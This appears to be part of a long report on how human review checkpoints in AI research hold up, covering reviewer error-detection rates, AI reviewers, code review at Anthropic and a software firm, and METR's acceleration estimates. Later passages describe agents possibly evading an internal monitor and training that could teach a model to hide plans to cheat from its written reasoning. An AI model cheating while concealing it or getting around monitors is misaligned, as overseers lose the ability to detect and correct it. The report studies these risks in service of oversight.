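Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, tested 607 reviewers at the BMJ, a general medical journal. Each reviewer got the same three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. They therefore detected about 31% of the major errors, so the 30% in the cost model is realistic for a single reviewer, at least in medicine.

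Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments, and were more likely to miss errors about the context of the study. Adding reviewers therefore helps less than it would if each found errors independently. Three reviewers with an independent 30% chance of finding each error would together find 66% of them, but they will find fewer if they all notice the randomisation and overlook the context.

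Training made little difference at the BMJ. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concludes from ten studies that training may slightly improve error detection. More time might help more. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that reviewers in a BMJ training trial spent just under two hours on a manuscript, whether or not they had been trained. On Lijo's search curve, someone who finds 30% of the errors in 110 minutes would need almost 12 hours to find 90%. If agents doubled their output and the same people had to approve all of it in the same total time, that person would have 55 minutes per manuscript and would find 16% of the errors. The 12-hour and 16% figures are extrapolations from a simple model.

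Hurried review may also change what people submit. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this in academic publishing, called the review death spiral. When submissions outgrow the supply of reviewers, decisions become more random. Weak papers then have a better chance of acceptance, so people submit more of them and the overload gets worse. A lab whose agents can resubmit with almost no effort could have the same problem.

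Human verdicts are fairly random even without this pressure. In 2014 and 2021, the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) notes that in both years one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other had accepted. But by Yamada and colleagues' figures, human reviewers accepted only 17% of the papers that their counterparts had rejected, compared with about half for the AI Scientist's reviewer. This strictness matters for safety findings, because wrongly accepting one usually does more harm than wrongly rejecting one.

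### AI reviewers on flawed papers

Several research groups have tested AI reviewers on papers with planted errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Nguyen and colleagues used papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors, from subtle slips to blatant contradictions, in recent astrophysics and machine-learning papers.

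| Papers and reviewers | Share of planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Medical papers, one human reviewer (major errors, 2008) | 31% |
| Psychology papers, best AI system | 71% |
| Psychology papers, all AI systems pooled | 93% |
| Papers from eight fields, best AI system | 71.6% |
| Papers from eight fields, six models pooled | 83.3% |
| Astrophysics papers, best AI system | 70.6% |
| Machine-learning papers, best AI system | 81.1% |

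The human figure comes from different papers with different errors, so the table does not prove that AI is more than twice as good. AI reviewers also get more chances to be right. Litvak's best system, GPT-5.5, wrote 512 comments on ten papers, or about 51 per paper, while the human reviews in Kim and colleagues' study contained about nine criticisms each. Spending two minutes on each AI comment would take about an hour and 40 minutes per paper, nearly as long as a BMJ review takes.

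That time is well spent only if most of the comments are right, which Litvak did not measure. Zubeldia and colleagues measured false positives on copies of the papers without planted errors and found rates below 10% for most systems. However, they counted only clear claims of error, not vaguer complaints. Users of Nguyen and colleagues' public reviewing tool liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked, and complained mostly about false alarms and nitpicking. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes one remedy, in which a second AI rechecks each reported mistake and removes the false ones before anyone reads the list.

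The detection rate also depends heavily on the model and its instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9% of the astrophysics errors when Zubeldia and colleagues asked only for a referee report, and 37.3% when they gave it detailed instructions. GPT-5.5 found about 61% either way. Two smaller models from other developers, trained on scientific reviews, found less than 3%. A company that replaces a human reviewer with an AI reviewer could therefore get anything from a check that catches most errors to one that catches almost none, and it would need to plant errors of its own to find out which.

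### What AI reviewers miss

Seven of Litvak's 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers reported every measure and every excluded participant, along with the details of their preregistration (a plan published before the study). Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published the one that worked, so a careful reviewer would have asked for them. The commenter on Carlsmith's essay had a similar worry, doubting that anyone could check an AI's claim that a paper had overlooked nothing.

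AI reviewers also share blind spots. If the nine foundation-model configurations on Litvak's leaderboard had missed errors independently, their pooled reviews would have missed about one error in 2,000. Together they actually missed nine in 100. Pooling is still cheap and worthwhile, since GPT-5.5 alone missed 29, but another model of the same kind is unlikely to find the remaining nine.

Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from the original human reviewers and some from AI. Two AI reviewers of the same paper made similar points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two humans. A panel of three AI reviewers therefore offers less variety than a panel of three people, which is consistent with Pfau's argument about shared errors.

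The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, against 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI was limited to five criticisms per paper, so it could pick its strongest, which the humans had no reason to do. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated humans. The AI reviewers lost track of long supplementary files, misunderstood the conventions of a subfield, or treated a minor issue as a serious one. No human had raised about a quarter of the points the AI reviewers made, which is a good reason to add an AI reviewer even where human reviewers remain.

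### People who read the AI's review first

Many companies will want to keep both the AI and the human reviewer, and let the person start from the AI's list of errors. If an AI finds 70% of errors and a person independently finds 30%, together they find 79%. If the person only checks the errors on the AI's list, the two together find at most 70%, and the human checkpoint takes time without finding any new errors. The tendency to accept a machine's output and stop looking is called automation bias.

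*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a controlled experiment in which 29 developers reviewed code unaided, with an AI-written review, or with a perfect list of the issues planted in the code, which the experimenters passed off as an AI's. On average, the developers kept 89% of the issues that the AI had identified, which could be sensible if those issues were real. More worryingly, developers who started from the AI's review found no more high-severity issues than those who worked alone. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which summarises the experiment, the AI's review redirected developers' attention and helped them find more minor issues, but it saved no time.

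The AI reviewers of 2024 were much weaker than today's, and a better one would point to more of the serious problems. Its list would be more useful, but would also give people more reason to trust it and look no further. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a study of an automated reviewer in industry, one developer expected colleagues to skip a problem because "the bot would have written it". A team can avoid some of this by having people write down their own findings before they see the AI's. It could also ask them to look only for what AI reviewers tend to miss, such as omissions.

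### Code that passed its tests

For code, an automatic test can replace the reviewer. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how far the two disagree. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a real problem from an open-source project and runs the project's tests on the agent's solution. METR, a research group that tests AI agents, asked four maintainers, who decide what goes into such projects, whether they would merge 296 of these solutions, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers also judged 47 human solutions that the projects had merged. They did not know whether a human or an agent had written each solution.

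The maintainers would have merged only 68% of the human solutions, so this checkpoint is noisy too. METR's figures imply that about 56% of the agents' solutions passed the tests, but that the maintainers would have merged only about 21%. To allow for the noise, METR divides the maintainers' rate by 0.68, which raises it to about 31% and narrows the gap between the two rates from 35 to 24 percentage points.

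By these figures, passing the tests raised the chance that a maintainer would merge a solution from 21% to 37%. The score is therefore useful for comparing two agents over hundreds of problems, but it is a poor basis for accepting any particular piece of code.

How much these rejections matter depends on the maintainers' reasons. Some rejected code because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, which hardly matters for experimental code that a capabilities team will delete next week. Others found that the code did not solve the problem, or broke something else, even though it had passed every benchmark test. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also flagged more of these functional failures in its work.

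Tests can also be too strict. METR had the maintainers review 31 failed solutions to 27 problems, and they would have accepted a failed solution to only one problem. OpenAI also found coding benchmarks with tests that were too strict because developers often write tests for one particular fix rather than for every valid one. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) recommended switching to another benchmark because SWE-bench Verified was increasingly contaminated.

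METR does not conclude that agents cannot write code that maintainers would merge. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer can usually revise. The newest model in the study was from late 2025, so the gap may well be smaller now. But a team cannot tell from the benchmark whether the gap has shrunk, because the score would be the same whether or not maintainers liked the code.

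### Choosing the next step

Besides reviewing finished work, researchers decide what to try next many times in every project. Anthropic has tested whether its models could make these decisions. It searched records of its researchers' work with Claude and found 129 moments at which the researcher took a direction that led nowhere for a while. Each model saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which knew how the session had ended, compared the proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated the model's proposal better 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026.

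Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's move was already strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time.

Much of the difference comes from how Anthropic picked the moments. If a model were exactly as good as the researchers, and both independently chose a good step half the time, the model would score about 50% on the detours and close to zero on the strong moments. Anthropic selected the detours because the researcher had chosen badly, so the model would win whenever it chose well, which is half the time. At the strong moments the researcher had already chosen well, so the model could rarely do better. Neither score measures whose judgement is better overall.

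Whether the models' proposals are usually better depends on how often researchers take detours. If the two sets represented all decisions, and the models won 64% of the time at detours and 20% elsewhere, their proposals would be better more often than not only if detours made up over 68% of decisions. Few research groups take detours that often. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because the models faced the same moments, but there were only 129 of them, so each figure is uncertain by about eight or nine points either way.

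Hindsight could have pushed both results further in the same direction as the selection did. The judge had information that the detour had failed, but nobody had tried the model's proposal. At the strong moments, it had information that the researcher's choice had worked. Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge simply favoured a model's proposals. The results show that it didn't, but they don't establish that its judgements were right.

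### Running the experiments to see who chose better

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, carried out the experiments that people and models proposed, so they needed no such judge. The benchmark has eight tasks in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results. A separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, so a model gains nothing by being a better programmer. Each attempt is limited to 40 hours on one H100, a processor for AI work.

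Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had the same budget and coding agent but could not use AI to plan experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human baseline. If a model takes 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between tasks. The comparison favors the experts because it sets the models' typical run against the best human run. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results relative to the expert's has doubled only about every 14.6 months, so the models have mostly become faster at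 reaching good results.

Every task had a clear score that the researcher could check along the way. To test how much this helped, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of the tasks, and Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts had worked with the score visible. If the drop is real, it matters most for safety research, where teams often lack a trustworthy score.

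The models were also worse than the experts at deciding whether to believe a result. The strongest human attempts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. The same weakness let Wen and colleagues' agents build on lucky results. A rule requiring repeats would easily correct it without a human at the checkpoint.

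Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions by models and found none with a truly new component. The experts produced none either, so the test is weak evidence about whether experts or models would have the next big idea.

### Choosing what to study

TasteVal gives everyone the problem in advance. Judging which problem is worth working on is harder to test, because the answer may take years to emerge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the preferences of experienced safety researchers instead. The researchers scored AI-written proposals for safety projects, and models then predicted which of two proposals the researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5 was right on 60% of 92 pairs, while the paper estimates that another researcher would be right on 77%. Most models' results were hardly distinguishable from guessing.

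These 92 pairs were easy for people to judge, because Baig and colleagues kept only those on which researchers felt strongly confident and had given scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Before this filtering, and before pairs of researchers had discussed their disagreements, they agreed only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. A human checkpoint at which one researcher approves proposals may therefore be close to arbitrary. The benchmark also rewards agreement with people, so a model that judged proposals better than the researchers would get a low score.

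Outside safety research, the evidence also suggests that models are weaker at choosing questions than at designing studies. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) seems to point the other way. Given the literature as it stood in 2025, models made proposals that resembled what researchers published in 2026 in broad direction, but much less in concrete approach. But the study measured resemblance, and a good proposal may not match anything published. Agreeing with the field on a broad direction is also much easier than finding a question the field has overlooked.

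### Which checkpoints are becoming removable

When a reliable score exists, having a person choose the next experiment is the clearest candidate for a checkpoint that is optional rather than necessary. In such projects, the best models already use computing time more efficiently than experts, at about a thirtieth of the cost. A team that still has a person approve each experiment does so to keep human authority over the work or out of habit.

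A first reading for errors visible on the page, such as wrong arithmetic or a conclusion that contradicts the results, is close behind. In the cost model's safety example, a human review that finds 30% of errors leaves an average loss of 28 hours per output, while an AI review that finds 71% leaves about 12. After the AI review, an hour of a person's time is worth spending if the person would find more than about 9% of the remaining errors. In the capabilities example, the AI review leaves a loss of only about eight minutes, so an hour of human review would not be worthwhile even if it found every remaining error.

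Nobody has measured that 9% for AI safety papers. Kim and colleagues found that a single AI reviewer raised only 27% of the points that a human reviewer did, so people notice a good deal that AI does not. But in the experiment with 29 developers, people who began with the AI's list found no additional serious problems. For now, a safety team has reason to keep a human reader for what AI reviewers miss, provided that this person reads the work before seeing the AI's comments.

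Passing a set of tests is not enough for code that other results depend on. An AI reviewer might catch much of what the tests miss. Anthropic already uses one to read every proposed change to its code, but METR's study did not include one.

These tests give the least support for removing people from choosing the problem and deciding between safety proposals. They also give little support for having one senior person approve or reject, as organisations often do at these checkpoints. In Baig and colleagues' study, agreement rose from 53% to 68% when researchers discussed in pairs and only the judgements they felt strongly confident about were kept. This takes more human time per decision, but a project needs few such decisions, and a bad one can waste all the agents' later work.

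## Records from AI companies and software firms that changed their review

Companies have been changing how they review code as their agents write more of it. Their records cover months of ordinary work, far more than any experiment does, but they are harder to interpret because a company usually changes its tools, staffing and rules at the same time.

### Eight times as much code to check

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. Before February 2025, when Anthropic launched its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

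Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. But more lines take longer to review. An engineer who spent five hours a week reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need 40 hours to read it all with the same care, which helps explain why human review became a bottleneck.

Anthropic responded by having a Claude model check each proposed change for bugs, security flaws and other defects before it can merge. Engineers still direct and review Claude's work, and the company has not announced dropping any existing check.

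Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot website, and found that the AI reviewer would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users. These bugs had already got past the engineers and whatever tests were in place at the time, and a new reviewer is valuable only for the errors that other checks miss. A third is therefore a better result than it may seem next to the 71% of planted errors that the best AI systems found in psychology papers.

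The figure is a limited guide to the future because people wrote the code behind those incidents. Claude now writes most of the new code, and a Claude reviewer may overlook the mistakes that a Claude author tends to make. Anthropic also gives no false-alarm rate, which matters if an engineer has to look into each alarm.

Catching a third of the bugs would also fall well short of offsetting the extra code. If bugs rose in proportion to the code, there would be eight times as many, and an AI reviewer that caught a third would still leave more than five times as many as before. It would have to catch seven out of eight to keep the number of incidents steady. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code is now about as good as human code, but even then the total number of bugs would rise with the amount of code.

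Anthropic has other evidence that the code is improving. Its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than a year ago. By May 2026, Claude was succeeding at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, compared with about 26% six months earlier. Another Claude judges these sessions and counts one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. Fewer corrections may mean that the code is better, or that people are watching less closely. A session containing a mistake that neither the user nor the judge noticed would still count as a success.

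For some work, the outcome is a good check. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors (failed requests to Anthropic's service) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer overseeing it estimated the job would have taken a person four years. Reading 800 fixes at half an hour each would take ten working weeks, but the error count showed almost at once that the fixes worked. The count would not show whether a fix had caused a different problem elsewhere.

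The queue has also grown outside code review. Anthropic's employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so somebody has to choose among them. People can also lose track of work they nominally direct. One employee wrote that when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." This is only one remark, but Bodkin and colleagues designed their spot checks to detect this loss of understanding.

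### Measuring how much AI leads and how much people see

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three things for AI companies to track: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee and stop agents' actions, and how a company divides its computing power. The proposal came after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading companies to coordinate on slowing down.

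The research measure separates work in which AI collaborates with people from work that AI leads. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that the difference is who makes the consequential decisions, such as which direction the research should take. The measure is therefore close to a record of which human checkpoints are left. A researcher who approves every step of a plan that Claude drew up may still hold all the formal authority while AI leads the work. A company-wide average could also hide a large difference between the capabilities and safety teams, and only separate figures would show which team has handed more decisions to AI.

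Oversight is harder to reduce to one number, partly because agents now pass dozens of tasks to other agents. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a week. An AI monitor checks every action and flags one in a thousand, and people read a tenth of the flagged ones. The company could truthfully report that it monitors 100% of actions, although people read only 100 a week. Nobody would see a harmful action that the monitor failed to flag. The number of actions people read is at least as useful for judging the human share of oversight as the monitor's coverage.

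Coverage is also of little use if agents can get around the monitor. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it stood in July, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this.

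Wheatley reports that Anthropic regards computing power as one of the inputs to AI research that outsiders can verify most easily. The share that goes to safety research would show how much a company is prepared to spend on it. But more computing power does not relieve a shortage of reviewers, so a company could double its safety team's computing budget and end up with twice as many findings that nobody has read.

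Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations monitor figures like these, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment staff. In a first attempt at such a check, METR planned to examine how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. So nobody outside the company has confirmed the split.

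### METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is moving

The dropped check was part of a larger study. METR had the equivalent of two to three full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The staff held about fifteen interviews and looked at internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

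Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of bottlenecks, so readers have to trust much of the assessment without seeing the evidence. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises the redactions, a pressure that might also make an auditor reluctant to fail a team.

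METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not surprise it. The estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Bot Mutiny gives the main results:

| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
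|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from one jump.

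METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not a cause, but thinks other factors contributed in late 2025.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the work AI has not sped up. If the pace doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raised it by a factor of 1.8. If the automated work now took no time, Amdahl's law implies that the remaining work would account for 56% of the original time. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the overall speedup, with the same 80% share, the figure falls from 81% to 38%. The calculation gives only a sense of scale, because model development is not a single project with a fixed list of steps.

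It also does not show how much of the remainder is human review. Some of it must be time spent waiting for experiments to run, and human ideas are probably another part. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers reported "signs of life". People were still doing work in those parts that Anthropic could not have dropped.

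An eightfold increase in code is much larger than a doubling in the speed of model improvement. Part of the gap must be that lines of code overstate output. In a March 2026 staff poll, Anthropic's researchers estimated that their output had increased about fourfold. The rest could come from slow review, limited computing power, or the fact that writing code was never the slowest part of the work. Each explanation has different consequences for a company deciding which human checkpoints to drop, but the details that could distinguish between them are redacted.

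METR disclosed its overall outlook, which *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises as finding no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is consistent with Anthropic's complaint about code review, because a checkpoint can slow a company's work without preventing it from accelerating, especially if the company can hand more of the review to AI when the queue gets too long.

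The study doesn't measure the speed of safety research. A benchmark index rises when models become more capable, so a year of excellent work on detecting deception wouldn't change it. News coverage tended to omit this limit. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate applies only to capabilities on well-specified tasks, where scores are easiest to trust. If safety research has sped up less than that, Anthropic's safety teams are falling behind its capabilities teams. If it has sped up as much, the checkpoints in safety work are less of an obstacle than the theory suggests. Data on the use of computing power would have helped a little, but an outsider would also need to know how long safety findings wait for a person.

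### One set of figures and three verdicts

People also have to judge what such measurements mean. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic meets this threshold when capabilities are advancing, or will soon advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is plausibly the reason.

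In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

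The benchmark data cannot settle the dispute about doubling, because the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2. Someone has to decide how much weight to give the redacted evidence, whether the right baseline is the average earlier pace or the fastest sustained one, and whether a probable doubling is enough to act on. This is a fuzzy task even though every input is a number. The decision also takes little time compared with the research it governs, so automating it would hardly speed Anthropic up. Shortening the many small reviews that come before it would save far more time.

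### A firm that ordered twice the output

The effect of pressure on those small reviews is clearer at an ordinary software firm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output of pull requests, or proposed changes to the shared code, with the help of AI. The number per developer did double, and about 90% of all pull requests eventually came from AI.

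The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier size, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read. Reviewers approved roughly twice as many changes without writing a comment, and these approvals accounted for most of the additional load. Late in the period, the company also began to send changes through AI review and automatic approval, which shortened the wait for many of them. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review, and that its reviewers had not become faster.

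Yet the usual signs of trouble did not appear. The company merged about the same share of pull requests as before, and developers later reverted, or undid, a smaller share. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use the company had reached by April 2026, reverts per developer had risen to 1.4 times the earlier level and all pull requests per developer to 1.8 times. The revert share therefore fell by a little over a fifth.

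This is the best evidence so far that a firm can loosen human review of code without obvious harm. The share of changes reverted gives a company no reason to restore the old process, but the number of failures might, because reverts per developer were still 40% higher than before.

But several changes happened at once, so the study cannot isolate the effect of lighter review. AI may have written better code than the developers, which would have hidden the damage done by careless approval. The AI reviewers may have caught problems that people no longer looked for. Or the old reviews may have prevented few reverts, in which case the company lost little by weakening them. Only this last explanation would justify dropping the review without replacing it.

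Developers may also have become more likely to fix a bad change than to revert it, because an agent can write the repair in minutes. Each repair would then count as another pull request. A company that approved every pull request would have a perfect merge rate, and He and colleagues caution that the steady merge rate indicates little about quality once review has become lenient or automatic.

### Review that fades without a decision

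Silent approvals are a poor compromise. Dropping a review at least saves time in exchange for more errors, whereas a team whose reviewers click "approve" without reading may still wait hours or days for each click and get little protection in return. Suppose a change waits a day for a reviewer who once found 30% of errors and now finds 5%. The team waits just as long for a sixth of the benefit, and the company's records would still list every change as reviewed by a person.

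Human review has also declined in open-source AI projects. In the code changes that Bodkin and colleagues analysed, people were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to review those with detectable AI use than those without. The decline was much steeper among fleet operators, who apparently direct many agents at once. They produce the most work per person, and their changes have become the least likely to be reviewed. Someone other than the author reviewed about half of their changes in early 2024, but that share later fell below 30%.

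Probably few of these projects deliberately decided that 70% of such changes no longer needed a reader. A project leader who limited each reviewer to, say, 20 changes a week would have to choose openly between hiring reviewers, slowing the agents and naming the kinds of change that can be merged unread. The last option is often sensible, because a correction to a help page and a change to the script that scores every experiment both count as one pull request. Hurried reviewers who treat them alike will waste attention on the first and give too little to the second.

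The pressure behind this drift is growing. Developers recorded about a billion commits, or saved code changes, on the code-hosting site GitHub in 2025. By mid-2026 they were recording 275 million a week, according to Anthropic, or about 14 billion a year. Not all of these changes needed a reviewer, but the number of people who can review code has not grown fourteenfold.

### What a revert can reveal

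A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. An outage is even easier to notice, since users complain. Counts of reverts and outages don't include bugs that make a result slightly wrong without breaking anything.

The revert share can therefore improve while the code gets worse. Suppose a firm makes 1,000 changes a month, of which 100 are faulty, and its developers notice and revert 30 of those. A year later it makes 2,000 changes a month, of which 240 are faulty, and its busier developers revert 48. The revert share has fallen from 3% to 2.4%, but the number of faulty changes left in the code each month has risen from 70 to 192.

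The cost model shows how much worse this problem is for safety findings. An error becomes visible if the reviewer misses it and a downstream filter catches it, which happens with probability p·(1 − d)·b. It becomes a silent failure with probability p·(1 − d)·(1 − b). With the earlier invented figures (agents are wrong 10% of the time and reviewers find 30% of errors), dropping the review has these effects:

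| | Capabilities output | Safety finding |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a filter catches an error | 95% | 20% |
| Visible errors, with review | 6.65% | 1.4% |
| Visible errors, without review | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| Silent failures, with review | 0.35% | 5.6% |
| Silent failures, without review | 0.5% | 8.0% |
| Outputs needed before and after the change to detect the rise in visible errors | about 1,400 each | about 7,300 each |

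About 1 in 20 errors stays hidden in the capabilities work, compared with 4 in 5 in the safety work. A safety team that dropped its review and tracked only visible errors would see a rise of 0.6 percentage points and miss a rise of 2.4 points in hidden errors.

A safety team would probably not notice even the visible rise. The last row of the table gives the number of outputs a team would need both before and after the change for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. A firm with 802 developers can produce 7,300 pull requests in weeks or months. A safety team that completes 100 findings a year would need over 70 years to produce that many before the change, and as long again after it. The agents, reviewers and models under study would all be different long before then, so a safety team cannot learn from experience in the way a software firm can.

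### From software to safety findings

Some of the software evidence applies to safety research, because much of that research is software. When a script crashes halfway through an experiment, the fault is obvious in either field. A safety team can reasonably let an AI reviewer handle changes whose failure would be that obvious, and the records from Anthropic and from He and colleagues support doing so.

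These records offer less support for code whose output people accept without seeing it tested in use. Thousands of people use claude.ai, and a bug that stops it working becomes an incident whether or not anyone reviewed the code. A faulty honesty test has no such users to expose the fault. The team reads the score, perhaps feels reassured, and moves on to the next question.

A mistaken safety finding is also harder to undo than a bad code change. Reverting a change usually restores the code to a state that worked, but by the time a safety finding is withdrawn, a company may have relied on it to release a model, or stopped work on another safeguard because the finding made it look unnecessary. In the cost model, this is a difference in the loss from a silent failure, which revert counts don't measure.

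Software firms can also loosen review gradually, which is harder in safety research. A firm can let AI approve changes to one minor service, watch for a month and extend the rule if nothing goes wrong. This works because failures in the minor service resemble failures in important ones and show up quickly. Safety researchers could similarly start with findings about weak models, where a mistake does little damage and other evidence would probably expose it. But a clean record on weak models would not show that the same lighter review was adequate for a model that can recognise when it is being tested.

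To measure silent failures, a team has to look for them. It could pick 100 findings at random from those it accepted without human review and have people examine them. If 8% were wrong, one-hour reviews that find 30% of errors would catch only two or three of the eight. On Lijo's search curve, reviews of seven and a half hours each would catch about seven, but they would take 750 hours in total. Software firms could do the same for automatically approved changes with much less work, because a reviewer can run the code and see what it does.

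## Case reports: how errors in safety and capabilities work came to light

AI companies have also disclosed errors that nobody had run into, which reverts and outages would not show. The best documented of these concern the reasoning that language models write out before they answer.

### Rewards that could see a model's reasoning

Safety researchers read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs that it intends to misbehave. The reasoning is good evidence only while training doesn't reward the model for making it look good. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores each attempt at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scorer can see the reasoning, a model that writes down its plan to cheat may score lower than one that cheats without mentioning it. Training could then teach the model to leave its plans out of the reasoning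 while it continues to cheat.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to reward code in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. Those episodes involved operating a graphical interface, office work and some science and engineering. The same error had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know how much the error changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thinks it may have made the model better at keeping secrets.

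Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes two earlier incidents. In the first, Claude Opus 4's reasoning was exposed to the training signal, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this. In the second, a separate error exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic noticed this error and disclosed it in the model's system card, the document that reports a new model's test results. The much larger error in the same model later affected Mythos Preview.

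Before training Mythos Preview, Anthropic screened the tasks for ways to cheat, mismatches between instructions and rewards, and incentives to seek power. People read the tasks that scored highest for incentives to seek power. These checks did not cover whether tasks exposed the reasoning. Redwood Research guesses that several groups were building tasks in parallel and that nobody was responsible for preventing such exposure across all the tasks.

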